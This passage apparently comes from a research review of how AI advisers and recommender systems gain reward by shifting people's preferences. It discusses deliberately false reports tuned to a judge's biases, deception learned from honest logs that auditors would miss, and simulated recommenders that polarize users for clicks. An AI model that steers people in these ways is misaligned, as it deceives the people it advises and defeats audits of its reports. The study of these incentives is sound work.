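An invented example shows how long that can take. Suppose the developers of the ward tool reward it with the rating a clinician gives it after each shift. She likes full explanations and rates them 6. She rates bare alerts 0, but ten shifts of them would permanently raise that rating to 7. The tool gives up 60 points during those ten shifts and gains one point per shift afterward. Over 70 shifts, full explanations and bare alerts both earn 420 points. Over any longer horizon, the tool earns more by changing her taste. If she would rate bare alerts only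 6.1 after the change, the break-even point would be 610 shifts. The theorem guarantees that a break-even point exists but doesn't give its location, so a designer can't use it to determine whether a one-month horizon is safe.

The condition can also hold whether the change is good or bad. A tutoring program meets it if the pupil comes to enjoy algebra and so rates later lessons more highly, and so does a feed that turns its users into conspiracy theorists.

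Theorem 1 does not cover people who can change back, such as Bob, who returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. Influencing him yields more reward because of the particular numbers in his example. The same averaging argument should extend to people like him, as long as the long-run average includes the reward lost by keeping them changed.

### Adding up the scores of different selves

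The real-time reward adds scores from before and after the preference change as though they were on one scale. In another of the paper's examples, the person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and at 25 and 20 in her influenced state. She prefers doing nothing by five points in both states, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The real-time reward favors influencing her only because she gives higher scores in the influenced state.

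A defender of the real-time reward could reply that higher scores mean the person is better off, so the system is right to influence them. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes a person's welfare can be added up over time and that scores from different selves are comparable, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Letting natural Bob object more strongly doesn't settle the matter either. If he could scale up his −100 to outweigh all the later rewards, influenced Bob could scale up his 100 in response, and this could continue without end.

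This dispute matters for whether the influence is good for the person. The incentive exists either way, because the code that trains a feed adds up a user's clicks whether or not a click means the same thing after her preferences change as it did before.

### Scoring by what the person wanted first

An intuitive repair is to score every step by the person's initial preferences, so that changing her mind can't change the scores. The objective becomes

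U_IR = Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

with θ_0, her cognitive state at the start, used throughout. A developer would be doing roughly this by learning a person's preferences once, from feedback, and then training a chatbot on them over long simulated conversations.

Optimizing for the preferences Bob has when he signs up works if he starts in his natural state, because the optimal policy is then to do nothing. But if a friend has already made him a conspiracy theorist, the optimal policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later drifted back to his natural state, the policy would still show them to pull him in again, whatever he then wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their therapy chatbot example, a patient called Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot encourages them even though he would have come to question them on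 his own. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because a patient who is locked in may express the same preferences again.

Scoring by initial preferences can also push a person away from those preferences. The paper takes its example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. Left alone, he does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and loses the ambition that the assistant helped him act on. He initially rated the poet's life highly, so the optimal policy is to get him into it and keep encouraging him, although he now scores each step at −10. Lowering these later scores further would not change the optimal policy, so there is no limit to how badly this objective can do when measured by the real-time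 reward.

In both examples the person's own aims cause the problem, but influence can also come from how a shared task is rewarded. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot that cooks soup with a human, without speaking to him, in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each soup needs three onions and one plate. The human gets up to one extra point for each onion or plate he handles, depending on how much he enjoys that job, and he enjoys a job more after doing it. Suppose he starts out enjoying only plates. Under the real-time reward, the robot can gain by blocking the plates until he starts to enjoy onions, because a cook who loves onions earns three extra points per soup instead of one. Under a reward based on his initial preferences, the robot can gain by stopping him from ever putting an onion in the pot, even when that would speed up the soup, since one onion would start to change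 his taste.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either leaves some objectionable influence optimal or is too cautious to be practical.

### How the horizon changes the incentive

Influencing Bob increases total reward only at a horizon of three or more, so training for a shorter horizon can sometimes prevent the problem. A system trained over five steps cannot practise a form of influence that takes ten, and influence that it can carry out may not recover the reward it gives up before the horizon ends, as with Bob at a horizon of two.

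Clickbait is different because its benefit comes immediately. In the paper's example, a misleading headline gets more engagement than an honest news story, but it leaves the reader disillusioned, and she engages less afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest story earns the system 5, clickbait earns 8, and anything shown to a disillusioned reader earns 1. A myopic system chooses clickbait because 8 is more than 5. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns 9, while an honest story followed by clickbait earns 13. Over ten steps, the best plan is nine honest stories and then clickbait, for 53.

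The clickbait at the end appears because the system stops counting there. A system that looks at least two steps ahead and makes a new plan at every step will always choose the honest story next, so it never reaches the final step of its own plan. Carroll and colleagues note that reducing clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. (Read to the letter, their definition of influence misses the myopic case, because it compares cognitive states only up to the last action. It needs to include the reader's state after that action.)

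A single form of influence can be optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. The influencing policy gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, as the person tires of the influence.

| Horizon | Doing nothing | Influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is therefore optimal only at horizons from 6 to 15. Carroll and colleagues also build a deliberately contrived case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon but no even one. They expect real cases to be simpler, with the optimal policy switching between influence and no influence at most two or three times as the horizon grows.

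A real system can usually influence people in several ways, each rewarded over its own range of horizons. Lengthening the horizon to remove the incentive for clickbait may give the system enough time to gain reward from addictive habits, and shortening it to prevent that can bring back clickbait. How often this happens in deployed recommender systems has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the model.

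It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how much time the user would spend watching in the whole session. The system did not plan ahead, but its predictions depended on what users had done after similar choices in the past, including how they responded to later recommendations. When engineers repeatedly retrain the predictor on data from the latest version, each version improves on the last as in policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Carroll and colleagues argue that the process would therefore converge on the best long-horizon policy if the predictions were accurate and the environment did not change. Real recommenders meet neither condition, and they also rearrange the results to add variety. Still, a designer should take the horizon from the longest metric that the system predicts,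 even if the algorithm makes one choice at a time.

### How this incentive differs from the instrumental control incentive

An instrumental control incentive exists when a system's effect on a variable matters to its reward. A reward-influence incentive exists when the person's preferences will turn out differently if training succeeds, and either incentive can exist without the other.

With a horizon of two and the real-time reward, the optimal policy for Bob does nothing twice and earns 20. If Bob had nonetheless become a conspiracy theorist after the first step, the second step would have earned −100, for a total of −90. The reward therefore depends on the effect on Bob's state of mind, so there is an instrumental control incentive on his state of mind. This calculation extends the one-decision definition by changing the effect of the first action and keeping the second action fixed. There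 is no reward-influence incentive, however, because the optimal policy leaves Bob as he would have been anyway.

In the opposite case, influence is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The reward doesn't depend on the person, so there is no instrumental control incentive on her preferences. But if random actions would change those preferences, every optimal policy changes them, so the reward-influence incentive exists.

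| Case | Instrumental control incentive on preferences | Reward-influence incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, real-time reward, horizon 2 | yes | no |
| Bob, real-time reward, horizon 3 | yes | yes |
| Derek, scored by his initial preferences | no | yes |
| Reward for randomness alone | no | yes, if random actions change preferences |

The entry for Derek assumes that his later dislike of poetry doesn't change what he does next. His new preferences then can't affect the reward, and they change only as a side effect of the life he wanted, so all the harm to him is accidental. Some researchers have aimed to remove the causal path from changed preferences to reward and accept the side effects, assuming that accidental influence is usually milder. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, citing a counterexample from a simulated recommender that some of the same researchers built.

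The broader definition also has a drawback. A cognitive state can include beliefs, so the ward tool changes a clinician's cognitive state when it correctly warns her that a patient's risk is 0.8. Read literally, the definition implies that any tool that gives useful information has a reward-influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in belief alone should generally not count as a change in the reward function. They add that current methods of learning rewards from human feedback mix beliefs, moods and preferences, so anyone applying the definition must decide how to separate them.

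### What counts as doing nothing

The weakest part of the definition is the do-nothing policy. It is clear enough for Bob, but a social media feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing the honest news story as doing nothing, because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it by default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. The choice determines which systems have a reward-influence incentive. With honest news as the baseline, a myopic system that chooses clickbait has one, and a far-sighted system that keeps choosing news does not. With clickbait as the baseline, the reverse is true, even though both systems behave as before.

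Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify some kinds of content face the same problem. They have compared algorithmic feeds with reverse-chronological feeds, other recommender systems, random recommendations and no platform at all, and each comparison measures something different about the same feed.

Doing nothing is not necessarily neutral, either. If Bob's friends are slowly drawing him into conspiracy theories, a system that keeps him out of them by showing him good reporting has influenced him, while one that stays silent as he is drawn in has not. On a hospital ward, the realistic alternative to a new tool is usually the old one, which has already shaped how clinicians think. Carroll and colleagues accept that the inaction baseline is hard to define in practice but consider it useful for theory. Where designers can't say what inaction would be, they advise more caution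 about influence.

Later work questions whether a person's natural path can serve as a fixed reference point. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) stresses that values also change through cultural drift, generational change and sudden shifts in circumstances. A system that aims at a person's current preferences will therefore miss its target even if it has no influence on her. The paper also describes how a recommender's suggestions contaminate its later training data and make users more alike. If so, records of how people behaved while using such a system are a poor guide to how they would have changed without it.

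*Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from the DR-MDP but does not try to avoid influence, which it considers unavoidable and not bad in itself. One of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives allows only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could have. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. *Constructive Alignment* takes this as a sign that caution alone makes alignment trivial without an account of which changes are good. It treats preference change as something for the designer to control, not as noise. Inaction then matters less as a baseline, but the designer has to justify why a maths tutor may change its pupils' tastes and a conspiracy feed may not change its users'.

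## How accurate models of the person change the gain from steering

The proofs so far assume that the system has an accurate model of how people respond to it. In Carroll and colleagues' example, finding the optimal policy requires knowing exactly how a conspiracy theory affects Bob. The ward tool could gain from exaggerating only because it had an accurate model of how far the clinician moves toward each report. Real systems have to estimate these responses, and a bad estimate can eliminate the gain from steering. Xu and Dean analyze the simplest version of the problem, in which one algorithm advises one person.

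### The response function

Xu and Dean call the person the judge, whatever the job. The algorithm observes detailed facts x about each case, and the judge uses only some of them, x′. From x, the algorithm calculates an ideal decision m, a number between 0 and 1, and then recommends a number n. The judge makes a decision y on the same scale, according to a response function g:

y = g(n, x′)

An algorithm trained for accuracy learns to recommend n = m, while one trained on the person's decisions learns to recommend whichever n brings the decision y closest to m.

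The function g is a curve that Gonzalez and Wu proposed in 1999 to describe how people perceive probabilities. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

g(n, x′) = δn^γ / (δn^γ + (1 − n)^γ)

The curve is easier to read in odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

judge's odds = δ × (recommended odds)^γ

The curvature γ measures how strongly the judge responds to differences between recommendations. With δ = 1 and γ = 1, the judge takes every number at face value, and a smaller γ pulls every number toward 0.5. The factor δ, which depends on the facts the judge sees, raises or lowers all his decisions about people who share those facts.

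The loan manager has δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, so he takes the square root of the odds he sees and treats an 80% chance of repayment (odds of 4) as a 67% chance (odds of 2). To make him act on odds of 4, the algorithm has to report odds of 16, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

### Full control

The algorithm has full control over a case if some recommendation would lead the judge to the ideal decision. This holds for every applicant the loan manager judges. He decides 0 if he sees 0 and 1 if he sees 1, and his response rises smoothly in between, so exactly one recommendation produces each decision from 0 to 1.

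If the ideal sentence for murder is always harsh, a judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder is still fully controllable, but no recommendation would get a mild sentence from him. Similarly, there are decisions that no report would get from the clinician who moves only a tenth of the way toward each report.

Full control can also require reporting probabilities more precisely than a screen shows them. To make the manager act as though the probability were 99%, the algorithm would have to report 99.99%. If the screen shows whole percentages, the highest report short of certainty is 99%, and he acts on that as though it were 91%.

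Correcting a judge this way can mean giving different false numbers for similar people. In another of Xu and Dean's examples, a judge who decides on pretrial release is more lenient toward women. A woman and a man should both get a decision of 0.4, so the algorithm reports 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. This makes the outcome fairer, but the two false numbers differ only because of the defendants' gender.

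The method would also work if the designers' ideal decision were a bad one. Xu and Dean worry about "accountability laundering", in which a supposed decision aid secretly controls the outcome while the judges remain accountable for it.

### Learning the response from honest advice

One might expect the algorithm to need some false reports to find out how the judge reacts to them. Xu and Dean prove that honest ones can be enough. Take two applicants who look the same to the manager but have different credit records, so that the algorithm honestly reports 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other. The manager acts on these as 0.67 and 0.5. In odds, the reports differ by a factor of 4 and his decisions by a factor of 2. Since δ is the same for both applicants, it cancels out, and

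γ = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5

Either decision then gives δ, which is 1 here. To learn how δ changes with the facts the manager sees, the algorithm also needs past cases in which those facts vary enough.

So while the algorithm is telling the manager only the truth, it can learn how to mislead him later. An auditor who checked every report from that time would find nothing wrong.

The proof assumes that the algorithm knows the form of the curve and that the judge applies it without noise. The model also assumes that the judge has no information of his own, which is more troubling here. If the manager discounts high scores because his interviews often turn up problems that the records miss, the algorithm fits that discount as a distortion and inflates its reports to cancel it. Xu and Dean leave this problem to future work, suggesting that an algorithm might ask the judge for his information or try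 to correct only his biases.

### When the estimate is wrong

A hypothetical example shows how accurate the algorithm's model of the manager has to be. The manager's true curvature is 0.5, and the applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the algorithm estimates the curvature as c, it reports odds of 4^(1/c), and the manager acts on odds of 4^(0.5/c).

| Estimated curvature | Report | Manager acts on | Distance from 0.8 |
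|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 too low |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.07 too low |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.14 too high |

An estimate of 1 leads to the honest report, because it means the manager takes numbers at face value. An estimate of 0.25 leads to an overcorrection that leaves the manager slightly further from 0.8 than honesty would. The break-even point is near 0.26, so any estimate between that and 1 improves on honesty. The range is narrower for some applicants. If the true chance of repaying is 0.6, the break-even point is about 0.33. Estimates above 1 are always worse than honesty, because they lead to a correction in the wrong direction.

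That is a wide margin for error, but a little bad data can push the estimate outside it. Suppose the manager felt cautious on the day he saw the honest 0.8 and acted as though it were 0.58. The two-applicant calculation would then estimate his curvature at 0.23, and steering on that estimate would be worse than honesty. An estimate from hundreds of decisions would average out such days.

People also differ, so a model of the average person captures only part of the gain. Suppose a second manager takes every number at face value. The best single report for both managers is about 0.87, which reduces their combined squared error by a little over a third. Reporting 0.94 to the first manager and 0.8 to the second would remove the error.

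### Advice that people follow only some of the time

A behaviour model can be much cruder than a curve. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) uses a single number, the adherence level θ, which is how often the person follows the advice. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done anyway. Low adherence is common. In a field experiment the paper cites, merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, and profitability fell by almost 6%.

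Their main example has five states and can represent a choice between treatments. A doctor can start a patient on a familiar treatment or a new one. The familiar one leads to good health, worth 1 per period from then on. The new one gives an immediate benefit of 0.1 and leads to the same good health if the doctor takes the right next step. But the doctor's habitual next step after the new treatment causes lasting harm, worth −1 per period.

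If each period counts half as much as the one before, the familiar treatment is worth 0.5 and the new one, followed by the right next step, is worth 0.55, so the new treatment is the best decision. But if the doctor follows each recommendation 90% of the time, recommending the new treatment yields only 0.455, because the doctor sometimes starts it and then falls back on the harmful habit. The recommendation is better than current practice only if adherence exceeds 95%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that at any adherence level between 0 and 1, there are cases in which advice that would be optimal if always followed does worse than current practice by an arbitrarily large margin.

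Below 95% adherence, the better advice is to keep using the familiar treatment. Like the throat culture recommendation, that is steering without deception.

Overestimating θ, the rate at which the person follows advice, is riskier than underestimating it. The best advice for a given θ also has the best worst-case result across all adherence rates of θ or higher. Since the system can always recommend current practice, it does no worse than current practice when it underestimates adherence, but this guarantee doesn't hold when it overestimates adherence.

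Partial adherence can also help. In a variant of the example, the doctor's habitual next step after the new treatment is better than the algorithm's, worth 3 per period instead of 1. Following the advice half the time then yields 0.775, more than always following it (0.55) or never following it (0.5). A system that persuaded the doctor to follow every recommendation would lose that benefit.

### Present, revealed and pursued

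*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between present, revealed and pursued incentives, which helps explain how the accuracy of a behaviour model changes the incentive to steer people. In the paper, an incentive is revealed only if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would learn the incentivised behaviour more often than by chance, and is hidden otherwise.

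The loan manager's curve and the reward determine whether the algorithm gains by reporting 0.94, and it gains whether or not it has learned this. A better model of the manager therefore does not create the incentive. The causal diagram has the same path from the report through the manager's belief to the reward, with or without the better model.

How much of the available gain the system can get depends on how accurately it models the person. Measured by squared error, an estimate of 0.7 removes 72% of the loss that remains under honest reporting, and the correct estimate removes all of it. An estimate of 0.25 increases that loss by 12%.

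An accurate model of the person can also reveal an incentive to mislead that is missing from the training data. Suppose developers reward a tool for good decisions but train it only on logs from a period of honest advice. Inflating a number would raise the reward, but the logs contain no inflated numbers. Without a model of how people respond to its reports, the tool would have to show people false reports to discover that they raise the reward, and noise could easily conceal a small gain. With a fitted model, it can calculate the effect of a report it has never shown. Its first false report can therefore appear after deployment, already tuned to the person who reads it.

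A learner may not pursue even a revealed incentive, because it lacks capacity or data, or because it can raise reward more in other ways. In a simulated news recommender, Krueger and colleagues found some evidence that competence matters, since only learners with more than 60% accuracy pursued the incentive.

### Do capable systems learn such models anyway?

A capable system might learn a model of the person's behaviour even if its developers don't fit one. Some recent theorems show that certain kinds of competence require a model of the environment, and an adviser's environment includes the person it advises.

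Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes in known ways. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment, and who has to judge their risk without any practice there. They prove that, in almost all such decision problems, an agent that can handle a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward. To recover the model, they mix two changes in varying proportions and find the mixture at which the agent's best decision switches, which determines a probability. When the agent's shortfall from the best possible reward is small, the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to it.

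The theorem does not cover advice, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the reward through anything in the environment, and an adviser's report affects the reward only that way. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that assumption. However, the algorithm in a shorter version of the work, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), recovers how every variable behaves except those that the agent's decision affects directly. On the ward, the report directly affects the clinician's belief. The algorithm also requires the decision to affect the reward directly, which a report on a screen does not do. This method therefore can't show that a robust adviser has learned how people respond to its reports.

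Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, come closer, because their agents act on an environment and change it. They measure competence by two numbers. The depth n is how many sub-goals in a row the agent can handle, and the failure rate δ is how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible. (This δ has nothing to do with the judge's leniency.) For agents with a depth greater than 1, they prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover the probability P of each change in the environment, with an error of at most

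√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot achieve together. On the ward, the goals might be for the clinician to treat at most 30 of the next 100 patients, or to treat more than 30. A competent agent pursues the goal that is more likely to succeed, so its choices reveal how likely the clinician is to treat. If she responds to some report by treating half the time, an optimal agent with a depth of 51 must encode that probability to within 0.1, and one with a depth of 201 must encode it to within 0.05.

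For myopic agents, which pursue only immediate goals, however, Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy puts no useful bound on any of these probabilities. A myopic adviser can still steer. To get the clinician to treat the next patient, it needs to find the report that works best, which it can do without knowing how often that report works.

The theorem has other limits when applied to advisers. It assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of the environment, but nobody can observe a clinician's beliefs directly. It also concerns agents that can achieve many different goals, and a ward tool trained on one reward may not be such an agent. An agent whose policy encodes a model also may not use that model to plan. The theorem is therefore most relevant to general-purpose agents that pursue long tasks with people. Carroll and colleagues found that the incentive to change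 preferences can also grow with longer horizons.

The same result might help overseers, because the recovery method needs only the agent's policy. A developer could in principle use it to find out what a system has learned about how people respond. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in randomly generated environments with 20 states, and it recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Applying the method to an agent that deals with people would be much harder.

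### Better models also help honest advice

A system that can predict when people will misuse its advice can also give better advice, which weakens the case against building behaviour models. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite an example from Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended a box size for each order and workers often overruled it. The algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress, which sometimes fit in a smaller box. Researchers identified the orders that workers were more likely than not to overrule and changed the recommendations for those orders. Workers then overruled the algorithm 19.3% less often and packing time fell by 4.5%, without anyone having to mislead the workers.

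Improving honest advice can also reduce the gain from exaggerating. Suppose the loan manager responds better when the system tells him that eight in ten similar applicants repaid, and this raises his curvature from 0.5 to 0.8. An honest report for the applicant with a 0.8 chance of repaying then leads him to act on 0.75 instead of 0.67. Exaggerating could still remove the remaining squared error, but that error is 87% smaller than before.

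This argument holds only when the reward matches the manager's own aim. If the lender rewards the tool for every approval, a manager who responds more strongly to the advice is easier to exploit. To make him act on 0.8 for an applicant whose true chance is 0.5, the tool had to report 0.94 before the change. Afterward it has to report only 0.85, a smaller lie that he is less likely to notice.

### When the person catches on

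So far, the judge's response has stayed fixed while the algorithm exploited it. Xu and Dean also consider a judge who realizes what the algorithm is doing and adapts. This judge reads probabilities correctly but wants a different outcome, such as more lending to a group he favours. In an example with invented numbers, he wants to act on twice the true odds, and the applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.5.

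| Round | Who changes | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The algorithm is honest and the judge doubles the odds | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | The algorithm halves the odds it reports | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | The judge works this out and multiplies by 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | The algorithm divides by 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | The judge multiplies by 8 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 6 | The algorithm divides by 8 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

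Whoever moved last gets the decision they want, so each gain from steering lasts one round. Meanwhile, the reports drift toward zero, and by round 20 the report for this applicant is 0.001. The judge could still decode it in principle, but a screen that shows whole percentages would by then display 0% for every applicant whose true chance of repaying is up to about 0.84. In the limit, the algorithm reports 0 for everyone except applicants who are certain to repay, and the judge treats any report above 0 as a 1. The judge has then lost the information in the reports, and the algorithm can no longer influence him.

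The players in this game take turns and never look ahead. To study the case where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, Xu and Dean adapt a 1982 result by Crawford and Sobel about "cheap talk", meaning messages that the sender can choose freely and the receiver can't check. If every true value had its own report, the judge could decode the truth and act on his own preferences. The algorithm would then gain by skewing its reports, so exact reporting can't be stable. Instead, the algorithm reveals only which interval the true value lies in, and the judge makes the best decision he can for that interval.

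At each boundary between intervals, the algorithm must do equally well by reporting the interval above or the one below. Suppose all true values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the judge wants every decision to be 0.05 higher than the algorithm's ideal. The most informative equilibrium then has three intervals, 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87 and 0.87 to 1, for which the judge chooses 0.32, 0.75 and 0.98. At a true value of 0.53, the first two decisions are equally far from the algorithm's ideal, so it gains nothing by reporting one interval rather than the other.

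In this example, the largest possible number of intervals falls as disagreement grows. It is seven when the judge's preferred decision is 0.01 higher, three at 0.05, two at 0.1 and one at 0.25, when the reports carry no information. Xu and Dean describe this number as nondecreasing in the disagreement, which appears to be a slip. They write in the next sentence that the best equilibria are more informative when the objectives are closer, which implies the reverse, as does Crawford and Sobel's result.

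Both players would be better off if the algorithm could commit to honesty. In the 0.05 example, if the algorithm is honest and the judge trusts it, the average squared error by the algorithm's standard is about 0.0025, because the judge always decides 0.05 higher than the algorithm prefers. In the three-interval equilibrium, that error is about 0.018, and the judge's decisions are also worse by his own standard. A developer can make this commitment by training the tool only for accuracy, provided the judge has reason to believe the commitment.

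This is a serious argument against steering, but it depends on the judge noticing. Xu and Dean do not model how he would detect manipulation, and they assume that he draws correct statistical conclusions from every report. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not reason that well even about honest predictions. In Sahbane and colleagues' signalling game, the receiver did better by continuing to trust a sender that lied in a tenth of rounds. With the numbers above, the algorithm gains about 0.0025 per decision from steering while the judge suspects nothing and loses about 0.016 per decision once he adapts. Steering therefore benefits the algorithm overall only if there are more than six decisions before he adapts for each one after.

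## Simulated recommender systems that shift their users' preferences

The proofs about steering assume a system that already has the best policy. A real learner has to find that policy by trial and error, and it may never try a form of influence that loses reward at first and earns it back later. To test whether learners find such policies, researchers have trained standard algorithms in small simulations where influencing users raises reward. They write the rules for how the simulated users change, so they can look up any user's preferences at any moment, which nobody can do with real people.

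### Learners that should have ignored the future

Krueger and colleagues began with two tests simple enough that a learner able to detect the incentive should act on it. In each, the learner can do the task as intended or give up some performance now to make the task easier later.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But whenever it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. If that variance is above 0.25, this lowers the total error over the two steps, but a learner that minimizes only its present error should never do it.

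The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. Permanent cooperation therefore earns 0 per step, and permanent defection earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the learner is giving up current reward to change the conditions it will face later.

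Plain learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a tuning method that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent copying, the learners often failed, although the loss and the reward had not changed.

This is partly because the copying step scores learners at the end of an interval, which favors those whose earlier actions set up good conditions. But some learners failed even when copying happened after every step. A learner that switches to defection earns 1/2 in its first round and −1/2 in every round after that, while the cooperators around it keep earning 0. The copying step soon overwrites the defector, so cooperation survives even though no part of the system looks ahead.

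Even without the outer loop, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, failed the dilemma in 10 of 30 runs, though Krueger and colleagues had to set its starting conditions to make this possible. The learner mostly repeats its last move, so it usually cooperates just after cooperating and defects just after defecting. In that experience, cooperating looks about as good as defecting. Telling a system to count only the current reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave myopically. In these two tests, moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier moves, removed most of the failures.

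### A news site that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, with more loyal types arriving more often. The recommender, a small neural network, puts one article at the top of the page and tries to predict which article the user will click. The user's type then becomes more interested in the top article's topic, which imitates the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. The type's loyalty to the site also changes, in proportion to how much the top article interested the user.

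The recommender can become more accurate by learning its readers' tastes, but also because those tastes have narrowed or because the readers who are harder to predict have stopped using it.

Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster than plain training, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and moved interests further overall. Krueger and colleagues stress that the shift happens "by construction" in this environment, and that their result concerns how much the training method speeds it up. The audience usually collapsed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Among learners of equal accuracy, population-based training produced a larger shift than plain training only above 60% accuracy, and a smaller one at low accuracy.

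The result also depends on the settings, and it holds when the user types start out about equally common and loyalty changes faster than interests. It is reasonable evidence that an apparently harmless change in the training method can lead a learner to exploit its influence on people, but very weak evidence about how far any real feed moves its readers, because the researchers chose how fast interests change.

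### Polarizing users to earn later clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained an algorithm that takes later rewards into account, unlike the news recommender, which has no explicit plan for its users. The algorithm makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and receives a reward of 1 for every click.

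Each of the five simulated users has three click probabilities, one per source. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for each of the others, and the centrist starts at 0.4 for centrist posts and 0.2 for each of the others. Seeing a post from the opposing side multiplies a partisan user's probability of clicking on her own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the probability cannot exceed 0.75. This rule simplifies the result of a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked.

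After training, the recommender treated left-wing users in three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed whom it was dealing with.
2. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it mainly showed left-wing posts to users who were now more likely to click on them.

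It did the reverse with right-wing users. Opposing posts have no effect on the centrist, and the recommender mostly showed her what she already liked. She is a rough control, since the recommender polarized only users whose polarization brought in more clicks. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not in its training.

The strategy increases clicks in a 30-post session if, to use an invented figure, each right-wing post multiplies the strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1. Showing her only left-wing posts yields 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing her seven right-wing posts first yields only 0.7 clicks from those posts, but raises her probability of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to the ceiling of 0.75. The remaining 23 posts then yield 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. As the theorem on long horizons predicts, the benefit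 depends on session length: the same plan only breaks even with 13 posts and yields fewer clicks than showing only left-wing posts in any shorter session.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude one that recommends at random for the first third of the session, then recommends only the source that has earned the most clicks per post. The crude policy earned similar rewards, which they take as a sign that training settles on polarization even where less harmful policies do about as well. But the crude policy also gains reward by accidentally polarizing people. Ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, which at the invented factor would raise the strong left user from 0.4 to 0.53. A recommender that never showed partisans the opposing side would be a cleaner comparison.

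The choice of algorithm also limits the result. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the optimal policy. In their simulation, the optimal policy was to polarize partisans, so the algorithm was bound to find it given enough training. The experiment shows that clicks alone carry enough information to learn this policy. Industrial systems use deep neural networks, which have no guarantee of finding the optimal policy, and Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that a deep network might have settled on a harmless policy even though one with higher reward existed.

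### Tastes on a circle

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender that plans ahead with a myopic one in the same simulated world. Users' tastes and types of content are represented as directions on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the user's taste and the item's content, so it is 1 when they match, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite.

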